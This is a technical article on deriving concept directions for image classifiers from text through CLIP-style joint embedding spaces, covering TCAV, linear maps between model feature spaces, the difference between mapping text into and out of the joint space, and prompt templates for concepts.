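# Concept directions defined from text through vision-language embedding spaces

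## Concept directions, example images and joint image-text spaces

A concept direction is a vector inside a computer-vision model that stands for something a person can name, such as "striped", "snow" or "pacemaker". Many papers call it a concept activation vector, or CAV. Researchers use concept directions to explain image classifiers. For example, they can check whether a model that recognises zebras depends on stripes, or whether a chest X-ray model reacts to the tubes in a patient's chest instead of the disease.

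Researchers usually find a concept direction by collecting images that show the concept and comparing the internal response of the model under study (the target model) to these images with its response to other images. Since 2022, some methods have let the user type a description instead. A second model, trained on images and captions, turns the description into a vector, and a learned link connects that vector to the target model, which in most cases was trained without text.

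### Features, class scores and directions

An image classifier has two parts that matter here. The backbone, which is nearly the whole network, converts an image into a long list of numbers, the features z. The final layer converts the features into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction. In most classifiers the final layer is linear, so the score for class k is

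sₖ = wₖ · z + aₖ

where wₖ holds one weight per feature and aₖ is a constant. Engineers call the layer that outputs z the penultimate layer. In a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that turns up in many of the experiments, z has 2,048 entries.

It is hard to interpret an image's features by reading 2,048 numbers. Researchers who use concept directions hope that the model still represents nameable concepts in a simple way. For example, two images might be identical except that the object is striped in one and plain in the other. If the difference between their features points in roughly the same direction whatever the object is, then that direction represents "striped", and an image's position along it measures how strongly the model represents stripes in that image.

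This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Much of its appeal comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, which says that networks represent every feature as a direction, from a weak form, which says that they represent some features that way. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is very hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue that a finding about one model, layer, concept definition and dataset does not carry over to others. Anyone using a concept direction therefore has to check it on the model they are working with.

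Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image encoders. They took a change such as "two becomes three" and examined it separately in handwritten digits, raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots. Within each setting, they paired every "two" with a similar "three", subtracted the features, and checked whether the differences lined up better than those of random pairs. The differences lined up better in 99.1% of 2,530 tests, but a direction from one setting carried over to another in only 52.2% of 13,984 tests. In one vision transformer trained on class labels, "clean to dirty" failed to carry over in 11 of 12 pairings of carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms. Directions for concepts whose visual cues stay the same across settings carried over much more often, in 94.6% of tests for age and 99.3% for dog versus horse.

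CLIP, the image-text model that most text-based methods rely on, was more consistent. Every cross-setting test for "two becomes three" was significant, but the agreement was weak. Sonthalia and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP's average was between 0.08 and 0.29 across settings, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a setting.

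This affects text more than images. Example images come from particular settings, which the user can see. The word "dirty" doesn't specify a setting, so one vector has to represent both dirty carpets and dirty kitchens, even if the target model has a separate direction for each.

### The example-based recipe

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the standard recipe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To get a direction for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, runs both through the target model, and records the features at a chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features. The concept direction v is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the side with most of the striped images. The target model doesn't have to be retrained, and the photos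 can come from outside its training data.

A classifier's weights may align poorly with the concept when the images also vary in other ways. Suppose stripes raise feature 1, while bright lighting raises features 1 and 2 equally. Stripes then move the features along (1, 0). But the classifier best separates striped from plain images by subtracting feature 2 from feature 1, which cancels the lighting, so its weights point along (1, −1). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites this kind of noise as a reason for poor alignment. Another method is to subtract the mean features of the random images from the mean features of the concept images, without training a classifier. In this example, the difference points along (1, 0) if the lighting is alike in both sets.

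If the classifier separates the two sets well, the model encodes the concept somehow. Whether the model uses the concept for its predictions is another matter, as *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) points out. Kim and colleagues approach it through the directional derivative, here called class sensitivity: how fast a class score rises when the features move along the concept direction. In symbols,

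Sₖ(z) = lim (ε→0) [sₖ(z + εv) − sₖ(z)] / ε = ∇sₖ(z) · v

which is the dot product of the concept direction with the gradient of the class score. A positive value for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small push towards stripes raises the zebra score. The TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the fraction of a class's images for which the class sensitivity is positive.

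At the penultimate layer, the gradient of wₖ · z + aₖ is wₖ for every image, so class sensitivity is wₖ · v. With wₖ = (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Since all images of a class share the same sensitivity here, the TCAV score for a single direction can only be 0 or 1. Ranking concepts at this layer therefore requires using the sensitivities themselves, with every v scaled to the same length, because doubling v doubles the sensitivity.

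Even random images yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with fresh random photos, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one case this filter removed a "dotted" direction that had scored high for zebras. However, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that when the true sensitivity is close to zero, extra example images steady the direction but leave the score unstable, because tiny fluctuations can still flip the sensitivity's sign. They replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function of the sensitivity.

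Kim and colleagues applied the method to a model that graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. For grade 1, the model was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. It also often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, which fits this finding. A doctor who saw the result said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

### What example images cost

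People had to label those retinal signs, but everyday concepts can take less work. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to find that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell". But in *LG-CAV*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) found that directions from few images are poor, and each new concept requires collecting more images. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) used 50 pairs of images, with and without the concept, for each direction.

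Search engines are little help in finding example images of medical concepts, and labelling the images requires a clinician. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, give this as the main reason to look for a cheaper method. They tested 5,000 sentences from radiology reports as concepts for a chest X-ray model. At 50 pairs per concept, the example-based method would have required 250,000 pairs of labelled images.

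A text-to-image generator could also supply the example images, with the rest of the method unchanged. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* and warn that generated images may contain artefacts and often lack the variety of real ones. Text-defined directions require no concept images, real or generated.

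### CLIP and the joint space

A model that places images and text in one space makes this possible. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Its two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of N pairs (32,768 in practice), then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. After training, an image vector c and a text vector t lie in a joint space and can be compared directly.

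CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes the image and a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a {label}.", then picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

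Zero-shot classification already uses directions defined by text. When the vectors have length 1, the similarity between an image and a fixed text is a dot product, so the text vector plays the same role as wₖ in an ordinary classifier. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates the weights of a linear classifier. Encoding "a striped object" therefore gives a direction for stripes in the joint space without using any striped example images.

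Defining a concept in words also lets the user state which concept they mean. A single photo contains many concepts, and as Radford and colleagues note, a learner that sees only examples has to infer which one the user meant. For example, Kim and colleagues trained a direction on photos of "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. Pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the people in the photos wore suits. A direction defined from text could show the same bias, since CLIP may have picked up the same association from its captions.

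Text-derived classifiers work much better on some subjects than on others. On ImageNet, CLIP's text vectors did as well as a linear classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class in the same feature space. On a set of flower species and a set of satellite images, they did worse than a classifier trained on one labelled image per class. Radford and colleagues also report weak results on counting objects and on spotting tumours in lymph-node tissue. If CLIP represents a concept badly, the resulting direction is likely to be bad too, however the vector is processed afterwards. Some of these weaknesses are in medicine, where labelled images cost the most.

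### From the joint space to the target model

The text vector for "striped" is in CLIP's embedding space, but the target model has its own space. If the target is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, its activation vectors have a different number of entries from the text vector, so their dot product is undefined. Even if the numbers matched, the dot product would be meaningless, because each model learns its own coordinates during training and entry 17 of one vector is unrelated to entry 17 of the other. The text vector therefore can't be used to interpret the target model without some link between the two spaces.

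Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided the obstacle in 2022 by using CLIP as the target model. They converted trained networks into concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of nameable concepts and then predict its class from those scores alone, so that a person can inspect and edit the reasoning. To do this, they projected each network's features onto concept directions and fitted a simple classifier to the projections. When the backbone was CLIP's image encoder, they could get the directions from CLIP's text encoder, using between 206 and 822 short descriptions per task instead of labelled images. They still used labelled images for a bird classifier and a skin-lesion classifier, which had no text encoders. They also cautioned that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue whitish veil" that can indicate melanoma.

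*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to arbitrary vision models. It built on the observation that a single linear layer converts one model's features into another's surprisingly well, even when the models differ in architecture and training. TextCAVs followed in August 2024 and LG-CAV in October. Together, these methods cover three routes from text to a target model.

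A learned function g(z) = Gz + b can map the target model's features z to an approximation of CLIP's image vector, which can then be compared with the text vector t in the joint space. Moayeri and colleagues used this method, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) reuses their map. *CE-FAM* (2025) replaces the linear map with a small non-linear network that takes in features from several layers. A linear map also gives a concept direction in the target model's own space, Gᵀt, because t · (Gz + b) equals (Gᵀt) · z plus a constant.

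Nicolson and colleagues instead map the text vector out of the joint space, using a learned function h(c) = Hc + d from CLIP's space to the target model's. They can then multiply the resulting concept direction with the gradient of any class score. At the penultimate layer, this requires no images. Moayeri and colleagues had also tried mapping from CLIP's space to the model's and found it less effective than the reverse, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most models they studied.

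The remaining method trains a vector directly, without a map. Both models process the same unlabelled probe images. CLIP scores each image against the text, and Huang and colleagues adjust a vector in the target model's space until its similarities to the images match those scores. This requires a separate training run for every concept, whereas a map, once fitted, only requires encoding each new sentence.

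## Fitting the linear map between the two models

A linear map between a target model and CLIP is easy to fit. It requires running both models on a large set of images and fitting a regression from one set of vectors to the other. The images need no captions or labels, since the regression only needs to know which vectors came from the same image. Deciding which way to map is harder. Mapping into the joint space and mapping out of it give different concept directions for the same text, even when both maps are perfect.

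### The least-squares problem

For each probe image, record the target model's features z and CLIP's image vector c. The map into the joint space is g(z) = Gz + b, with G and b chosen to minimise

mean over the probe images of ‖Gz + b − c‖²

Moayeri and colleagues used ImageNet's training images as probes and CLIP ViT-B/16, which outputs 512 numbers per image. With a ResNet-50 as the target model, G has 512 rows and 2,048 columns, or about a million entries. Fitting G takes 512 separate regressions, each predicting one CLIP entry from all 2,048 features. Moayeri and colleagues kept the map linear because a more flexible function could change what the features mean. A deep network might compute "striped" from information scattered across the features, and the user would then attribute to the target model a concept that it doesn't represent in any simple form.

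Linear regression has an exact solution. Let A be the covariance matrix of the features, and let M hold the covariances between features (rows) and CLIP entries (columns). Then

G = MᵀA⁻¹ and b = mean(c) − G · mean(z)

Moayeri and colleagues instead fitted the map step by step with stochastic gradient descent, and found that about six passes through the images (epochs) were enough. This worked well only if they first multiplied each model's features by a constant that brought the variance of the entries to 4.5. Some models produce features that hardly vary, and without rescaling, the fit suffers from limited numerical precision. In exact arithmetic the constant would make no difference, because halving the features would double G. Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2024), in *Zoom-shot*, also found the rescaling crucial for quick convergence.

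The right scaling factor is √(4.5 / current variance), which is 15 for features with a variance of 0.02. The formula printed in the *Zoom-shot* paper has this fraction upside down and would shrink such features 15-fold. Using one constant for the whole model changes only the length of a concept direction, while using a separate constant for each feature also changes where it points.

Later methods have mostly kept this objective. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) uses it unchanged. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) solves it in both directions and runs a sanity check on the resulting maps.

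### Checking the map on held-out images

A map with a million entries can fit its own training images too closely, so the test has to use other images. The usual measure for a regression is R², the share of the variance in c that the map predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖g(z) − c‖²) / (sum of ‖c − mean(c)‖²)

R² is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for a map that always outputs the average CLIP vector. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps between many pairs of models, including ordinary and self-supervised ResNets, vision transformers and several CLIP models. In many cases R² exceeded 0.6, and it was highest between models with the same architecture or the same kind of training.

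They also measured retained accuracy, which is the accuracy of the second model's classifier on features mapped from the first model, divided by its accuracy on the second model's own features. If the classifier gets 76% of images right with the second model's own features and 70% with mapped features, retained accuracy is 70/76, or 0.92. Many models mapped well into CLIP by this measure, although CLIP learned from captions and from different images. Maps from CLIP into other models did worse.

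Supervised vision transformers had retained accuracy above 1, meaning their mapped features worked better with another model's classifier than that model's own features did. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the transformers' richer features. Retained accuracy therefore partly measures how good the first model is, and a weak map from a strong model can still score well. It also covers only information that helps distinguish ImageNet's classes. With an R² of 0.6, the mapped features miss two fifths of the variance in CLIP's vectors, and a particular concept may well be in that part even if classification accuracy hardly drops.

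It makes sense to compute R² for the concept itself, because the map can lose a concept even when the overall average is good. For a text vector t, this is the share of the variance in t · c that t · g(z) predicts across held-out images. The calculation takes very little compute once both sets of vectors are saved.

Moayeri and colleagues partly explain why a linear map can work between models trained separately. They reduced each model's features to its 40 main axes of variation and refitted the maps between those axes. Among CLIP models, among supervised ResNets and among self-supervised ResNets, each axis in one model corresponded roughly to the axis of the same rank in the other. These models seem to have learned similar things and to give them similar weight. Supervised vision transformers lacked this correspondence but still mapped well, so a linear map doesn't depend on it.

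### How many probe images, and of what

Moayeri and colleagues found that a random fifth of ImageNet's training set, about 256,000 images, was roughly enough for the map to reach full accuracy. The images from about a third of the classes were also roughly enough, so the map carries over to kinds of object it was not fitted on. They ran both tests on maps into SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, not on maps into CLIP.

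Shipard and colleagues ran a similar test for CLIP with a small target model, MobileNetV3, and measured each map's zero-shot accuracy, averaged over nine image collections. With the plain least-squares objective, six epochs of training gave 21.5% accuracy when they used a fifth of ImageNet and 15.6% when they used 1%. But when they trained on the 1% for 120 epochs, to match the number of training steps on the larger set, accuracy rose to 22.3%. The smaller set, about 12,800 images, was therefore large enough, and the lower accuracy came from too few training steps. Using the exact formula avoids this problem, but it still requires more images than features, preferably several times more.

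The subject of the images used to fit the map matters far more than their number. Shipard and colleagues refitted their maps separately on unlabelled training images from each test collection. For DINOv2, a strong self-supervised vision transformer, accuracy rose from 5% to 58% on car models and from 25% to 75% on flower species. ImageNet contains few images resembling the car collection, so a map fitted on it has little chance to learn how car models differ. The average gain was around 20 percentage points for most target models but less than one point for MobileNetV3, whose features may not separate such classes well. Refitting made no difference on a collection of pressed plants, where CLIP itself fails.

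The probe images should come from the target model's domain and vary in the concepts of interest. For their chest X-ray model, Nicolson and colleagues fitted the maps on a training set of 368,945 X-rays and replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version for medical images.

### Mapping text out of the joint space

Moayeri and colleagues attributed the poor results of mapping out of CLIP to its lower dimension, which does make the regression harder because a linear map cannot recover 2,048 independent numbers from 512. Nicolson and colleagues still map out of CLIP. They train the maps in both directions together, using a fifth of ImageNet and 20 epochs for their ResNet-50, and then discard g, the map into CLIP.

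Their loss has two reconstruction terms and three cycle terms:

‖h(c) − z‖² + ‖g(z) − c‖² + ‖h(g(z)) − z‖ + ‖g(h(c)) − c‖ + ‖g(h(t)) − t‖

- ‖h(c) − z‖² fits the map out of the joint space: from an image's CLIP vector, predict the target model's features.
- ‖g(z) − c‖² is the least-squares problem from above. Nicolson and colleagues only need g for the cycle terms.
- ‖h(g(z)) − z‖ penalises features that change on a round trip through CLIP's space. For a ResNet-50 it can't reach zero on every image unless the features really vary in only 512 dimensions, because everything has to pass through 512 numbers.
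- ‖g(h(c)) − c‖ does the same for CLIP's image vectors, which pass through the larger space and could in principle return intact.
- ‖g(h(t)) − t‖ does it for text vectors, and is the only term that involves text.

A sentence has no features in the target model to compare h(t) with, so the only available test is to map h(t) back through G and check whether the result matches t. This test is weak because G reduces 2,048 numbers to 512. Many different feature vectors therefore map back to the same t, and the text term has the same value for all of them. As a result, h(t) depends mostly on how h behaves on images.

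The cycle terms also conflict with the reconstruction terms. Suppose each model had a single feature with variance 1, and the correlation between the two was 0.8. Least squares would set both G and H to 0.8, because shrinking predictions towards the mean reduces squared error when the correlation is imperfect. Mapping a feature to the other model and back would then multiply it by 0.64. The cycle terms push this factor towards 1, which increases the reconstruction error.

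Nicolson and colleagues' loss closely resembles the one in *Zoom-shot*, which came out earlier in 2024 and was instead meant to turn ordinary vision models into zero-shot classifiers. Shipard and colleagues use the same three round trips and add a distillation loss. Its targets are CLIP's similarities between images and 50 general prompts, such as "a photo of a dog". The similarities between g(z) and t, between z and h(t), and between h(c) and h(t) are all trained to match these targets.

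On MobileNetV3, the reconstruction loss alone gave an average zero-shot accuracy of 23.9%. Adding the cycle terms raised it to 28.4%, and then adding distillation raised it to 29.1%. Distillation without the cycle terms lowered it slightly, to 22.5%. Shipard and colleagues credit the gain to the text vectors, which plain least squares doesn't use. Longer training doesn't seem to explain the gain, because Moayeri and colleagues' version reached only 20.9% after six epochs on all of ImageNet. However, no run included the image cycles without the text cycle, so it is unclear how much of the gain is due to text.

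Shipard and colleagues also tested the map out of the joint space, by comparing z with h(t) directly. Average accuracy fell for every target model. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it fell from 40.6% to 28.1% for a ResNet-18, from 42.2% to 35.5% for a DenseNet-121 and from 63.6% to 60.8% for DINOv2. CLIP's lower dimension can't fully explain the drop, because a ResNet-18 has 512 features, as many as the CLIP vectors, and it lost more accuracy than the DenseNet-121, which has 1,024. Shipard and colleagues suspect the modality gap, a systematic offset between CLIP's image and text vectors. Accuracy may also have suffered because their loss lacks the term ‖h(c) − z‖², so h wasn't trained directly to reproduce the target model's features. For DINOv2, their map out of the joint space still averaged 48.6%, compared with 43.2% for Moayeri and colleagues' map into it.

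### The two maps give different directions

A more basic reason for the drop, which would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, is that the two maps measure different things about the concept.

Mapping in gives the direction Gᵀt. From the formula for G,

Gᵀt = A⁻¹Mt

The entries of Gᵀt are the weights from a regression of the CLIP score t · c on the features, so Gᵀt is the best linear detector of the concept, as CLIP scores it. It is also the direction in which a small step of fixed length raises the mapped CLIP score most.

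Mapping out gives Ht. If B is the covariance matrix of the CLIP vectors, the least-squares solution is H = MB⁻¹, so

Ht = MB⁻¹t

This is the change in features that goes with a change of t in the CLIP vector: if two images differ by t in CLIP's space, Ht is the best linear guess at how their features differ. (The cycle terms alter H somewhat, so the formula is exact only without them.)

Nicolson and colleagues use h(t) itself, which equals Ht + d. The constant d adds the same amount, wₖ · d, to the sensitivity of class k to every concept. So d can change the sign of a sensitivity, but it doesn't affect the ranking of concepts for that class unless the user first scales all the directions to the same length.

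A small example shows how far apart the two directions can be. Let the target model have two features, centred on zero and uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Let CLIP's image vector be c = (0.5z₁, z₂), so that each model's vector determines the other's completely and R² is 1 both ways. Then G multiplies the first entry by 0.5, H multiplies it by 2, and both leave the second entry alone. For a text vector proportional to (1, 1),

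Gᵀt ∝ (0.5, 1) and Ht ∝ (2, 1)

The cosine similarity between these is 2 / (√1.25 × √5) = 0.8, which most people would take as good agreement. Now take a class with weights (1, −0.8). Its sensitivity to the concept is

- mapping in: 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3
- mapping out: 1 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

One analyst would report that the concept counts against the class, and the other that it counts in favour. Scaling both directions to length 1 changes the numbers to −0.27 and 0.54, but their signs still differ.

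Mapping each step back into CLIP's space shows what happened. If the features move by (2, 1), the CLIP vector moves by (1, 1), which is the concept. If they move by (0.5, 1), it moves by (0.25, 1). This second step also raises the CLIP score, but mostly through the second entry, so it differs from the change the text describes. An image whose CLIP vector moves by (1, 1) gains 1.2 in class score.

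The two maps disagree because of the features' units. If we divide z₁ by its standard deviation of 2, both features have variance 1 and both maps give (1, 1). The class weights become (2, −0.8) in the new units, and the sensitivity is 1.2 either way. Real features are also correlated, so dividing each by its standard deviation is not enough in general. The two directions coincide if we first whiten both sets of vectors, transforming them so that all entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, and convert the text vector and class weights to match. The shared answer is then the one from mapping out. Moayeri and colleagues' rescaling to a variance of 4.5 doesn't whiten the vectors, because it uses a single constant per model.

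### Detector weights and feature changes

Directions from example images have the same problem, as in the earlier case of stripes and lighting. The distinction between detector weights and feature changes comes from brain imaging. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) examines when researchers can interpret a linear model's weights in terms of the brain processes under study. Its remedy is to convert the weights w into a pattern a, which describes how the measurements change with the quantity of interest. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the conversion as a = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements.

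In the example above, Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the conversion turns the detector (0.5, 1) into (2, 1), which is the direction from mapping out. In general, the pattern for Gᵀt is A(A⁻¹Mt) = Mt, while mapping out gives MB⁻¹t. The two match in the example because the entries of c are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Otherwise, Mt includes whatever tends to appear with the concept in the probe images. If snow usually appears with skis, the pattern for "snow" includes some of the direction for skis. The factor B⁻¹ corrects for this to the extent that snow and skis can be distinguished in CLIP's vectors.

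Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept directions. They made pairs of images with and without a concept, for example by printing a timestamp on photos of skin lesions or brightening X-rays of hands, so that the difference in features within a pair gave the true direction. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and for all three controlled datasets, patterns were closer to the true direction than classifier weights were. The weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

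The error carries over to estimates of class sensitivity. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues used a model with weights (1, −1) and a concept that moves the features along (1, 1), so the true sensitivity is zero. The sensitivity estimated from the pattern was always zero, while the estimate from the classifier weights was positive or negative depending on the angle of unrelated noise. They also trained networks on artificial birds in which a single body part, such as the beak, determined the class. TCAV scores from patterns showed the full dependence in all three networks, but scores from classifier weights did so reliably in only one.

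Scaling the features improved the results for classifier weights, but patterns still did better. But when Pahde and colleagues used concept directions to stop one network from relying on image brightness, patterns worked no better than some of the classifier weights, possibly because useful information was correlated with brightness.

In their work on mapping text out, Moayeri and colleagues and Shipard and colleagues judged their maps mainly by zero-shot classification. This is a detection task, and Gᵀt is the best linear detector by construction, so we should expect Ht to classify worse. In the two-feature example, Gᵀt reproduces the CLIP score perfectly, while scores from Ht have a correlation of only 0.86 with it, even though the map loses nothing. Worse classification is therefore not evidence that Ht is a worse direction for measuring class sensitivity.

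My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it ignored where it comes from: Pahde and colleagues studied directions from images, and text adds errors of its own. Still, the derivation is the same for both, and it favours Gᵀt for scoring how strongly an image shows a concept and Ht for asking what the concept does to a class score. The choice matters in current work. Yamauchi and colleagues map in and then compute class sensitivity, with a separate direction for each image:

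v = Gᵀ(t − sĉ) / ‖Gz + b‖

t and ĉ are the text vector and the mapped image vector, scaled to length 1, and s is their cosine similarity. The formula is the gradient of s with respect to the features. Subtracting sĉ removes the part of t that would only make the mapped vector longer, which doesn't affect the cosine. But v is still Gᵀ times a vector in CLIP's space, so it behaves like detector weights, and its sensitivities can have the wrong sign for the reason above. As a quick check, the user can multiply v by the covariance matrix A before computing the sensitivity. If the sign changes, the result depends on the choice of direction, and the user should not report it as a finding about the model.

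### Other ways to train the map

Least squares weights all of CLIP's variance equally. Moayeri and colleagues also tried training the map for classification. They encoded the names of ImageNet's classes with CLIP's text encoder and kept those vectors fixed. They then adjusted G and b using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, to make each labelled image's mapped features most similar to the vector for its class name.

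This method did about 5 points better than least squares on tasks close to ImageNet, but about 11 points worse on unrelated tasks, such as naming hair colours, textures and shapes. The map only has to keep information that separates the classes, so it can discard other information without raising the loss. Concepts are often part of that other information, so the drop on unrelated tasks matters more for concept directions than the gain on ImageNet-like ones. The method also requires labels. Vision transformers gained the most on the ImageNet-like tasks, 8.5 points compared with 1.5 for ResNets. Moayeri and colleagues suggest this is because the transformers tested had fewer features than CLIP's vectors have entries, which makes least squares harder.

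Neither objective takes any notice of how the target model classifies images. Moayeri and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a map that would, and that would need no images at all. Stack the text vectors of the class names as the rows of a matrix T and the target model's class weights as the rows of W, then look for a G with

TG = W

If this held, Gᵀt for a class name would equal that class's weight vector, and the mapped features would reproduce the target model's scores up to constants. With 1,000 classes and 512 CLIP dimensions, there are more equations than unknowns, so in practice the match could only be approximate.

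Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, pursue the same aim using images but not CLIP. They use an ordinary text encoder, which need not have been trained on images, to encode "an image of a {class}" for every class. They then train a small non-linear network to map the target model's features into the text encoder's space. For each image, the mapped features' similarities to the class sentences are converted to probabilities, and the network is trained to make these match the target model's own probabilities. If the target model gives an image 60% "goldfish" and 30% "tench", the similarities should give the same probabilities, whether or not the model is right. The training requires no labels. Across about 40 classifiers, accuracy dropped by 0.2 points on average. For a ResNet-50, it dropped from 76.13% to 75.80%.

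Sammani and colleagues are motivated by an objection to the least-squares map. They argue that once the features are in CLIP's space, the user is in practice interpreting CLIP rather than the classifier, and may bring in CLIP's faults, such as being misled by writing in an image. This is a strong objection to any method that bases its explanations on CLIP similarities alone. It is weaker for class sensitivity because that measure multiplies the direction by the target model's own gradient, although the direction still comes from CLIP.

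A weakness of the CLIP-free map is that no training signal connects the word "orange" with orange things. The map can score an image for "orange" because the text encoder places "orange" near "goldfish", and Sammani and colleagues rely on such associations. A classifier that recognised goldfish by their fins alone could therefore still receive a high score for "orange" on every goldfish. Matching the classifier's outputs guarantees that the map is faithful for class names, but for other words it depends on associations in language, which may differ from what the classifier learned from images. Moayeri and colleagues also trained a map only against class names, and it lost 11 points on unrelated tasks, which suggests that this risk is real.

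The non-linear map in *CE-FAM* takes features from every convolutional block, because a classifier may have discarded simple properties such as colour and texture by the penultimate layer. It averages these features over the image and joins them into one vector. If the user has a list of concepts in advance, an extra loss term trains the map so that the mapped features' similarity to each concept matches CLIP's.

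The extra layers helped only a little. The test measured how often the method highlighted the part of an image that shows a given concept, compared with outlines drawn by people. With a ResNet-50, the success rate rose from 23.4% with the last layer alone to 24.7% with all of them. Adding the list of concepts helped more (from 20.9% to 24.7%), and so did replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer image-text model (from 24.7% to 29.5%). The success rate for colours was still only 11.4%, although the early layers should have helped with them. CLIP-Dissect, an older method that assigns concepts to single channels of the network, reached 27.0% on colours.

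Extra layers and non-linear maps also have drawbacks for finding concept directions. A non-linear map has no fixed matrix G, so the direction has to come from a gradient and differs from image to image. A concept recovered from an early layer may also never reach the final one. The mapped features would then show that the network encodes the bird's colour even though the class scores don't depend on it.

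## Writing the text and correcting for the gap between text and images

Once the map is fitted, any sentence that CLIP can encode gives a concept direction. CLIP encodes the whole sentence, so words unrelated to the concept also affect the direction. The modality gap between CLIP's text and image vectors affects it too, because the map was fitted on image vectors. The gap mostly preserves the ranking of concepts for a class, but it can reverse the sign of a class sensitivity.

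### From a phrase to a vector

CLIP learned from captions, so users normally put a phrase into caption-like templates before encoding it. Moayeri and colleagues use seven, including "a bad photo of the {}", "art of the {}" and "a {} in a video game". For "red food", they fill in each template, encode the seven results and average the vectors. Averaging keeps what the seven share and weakens what differs, such as poor image quality or video games. All seven are short captions, so the average still contains a part unrelated to red food.

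Most templates expect a noun, so filling them with adjectives can produce ungrammatical phrases such as "a photo of the large striped". Canizales and colleagues use 69 templates, some of which, such as "a photo of a {} object", also suit adjectives. Moayeri and colleagues wrote separate prompts for colors ("a swatch of the color {}"), shapes ("a diagram of the shape {}") and textures ("a photo of something with {} texture").

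A context such as "in a tree" needs an object. Moayeri and colleagues added the phrase to their seven templates and filled each with all 1,000 ImageNet class names, which gives sentences like "a bad photo of the goldfish in a tree". Averaging the 7,000 sentence vectors leaves little of any particular object. CLIP encodes thousands of short phrases in seconds. Moayeri and colleagues also got similar results by writing "object" instead of the class names.

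Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, measured how much wording matters in a related task. They trained classifiers on CLIP's image vectors, then used text vectors to predict which groups of images the classifiers would get wrong, such as waterbirds photographed on land. For photos of faces, rewriting each group's attributes as a more fluent sentence raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance from 0.21 to 0.57. The gain was small for birds (0.59 to 0.65) and absent for simple coloured shapes. Averaging over several prompts then changed the rank correlation by less than 0.01 in all three cases, so writing one natural sentence may matter more than having dozens of templates.

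### Where the list of concepts comes from

A ranking can only include concepts that are on the list. For ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues asked a small language model three questions about each class: what people most commonly see around it, what its visual elements or parts are, and what broader categories it belongs to. They removed articles, duplicate plurals and anything longer than two words. Then, wherever concepts had text vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, they kept only the shortest concept.

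The length limit keeps the list tidy but excludes concepts like "man holding fish", which a class could depend on. The similarity filter also lets many near-synonyms through. The ten highest-ranked concepts for "bullfrog" include "toad", "boreal toad" and "western toad", which give the user little more information than "toad" alone.

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 is also less strict than it looks, because all of CLIP's text vectors have a common part that raises every similarity. Suppose this part makes up 60% of each vector's squared length. Subtracting it reduces a similarity of 0.9 to (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 0.75. A user who subtracts the common part before filtering should therefore lower the threshold.

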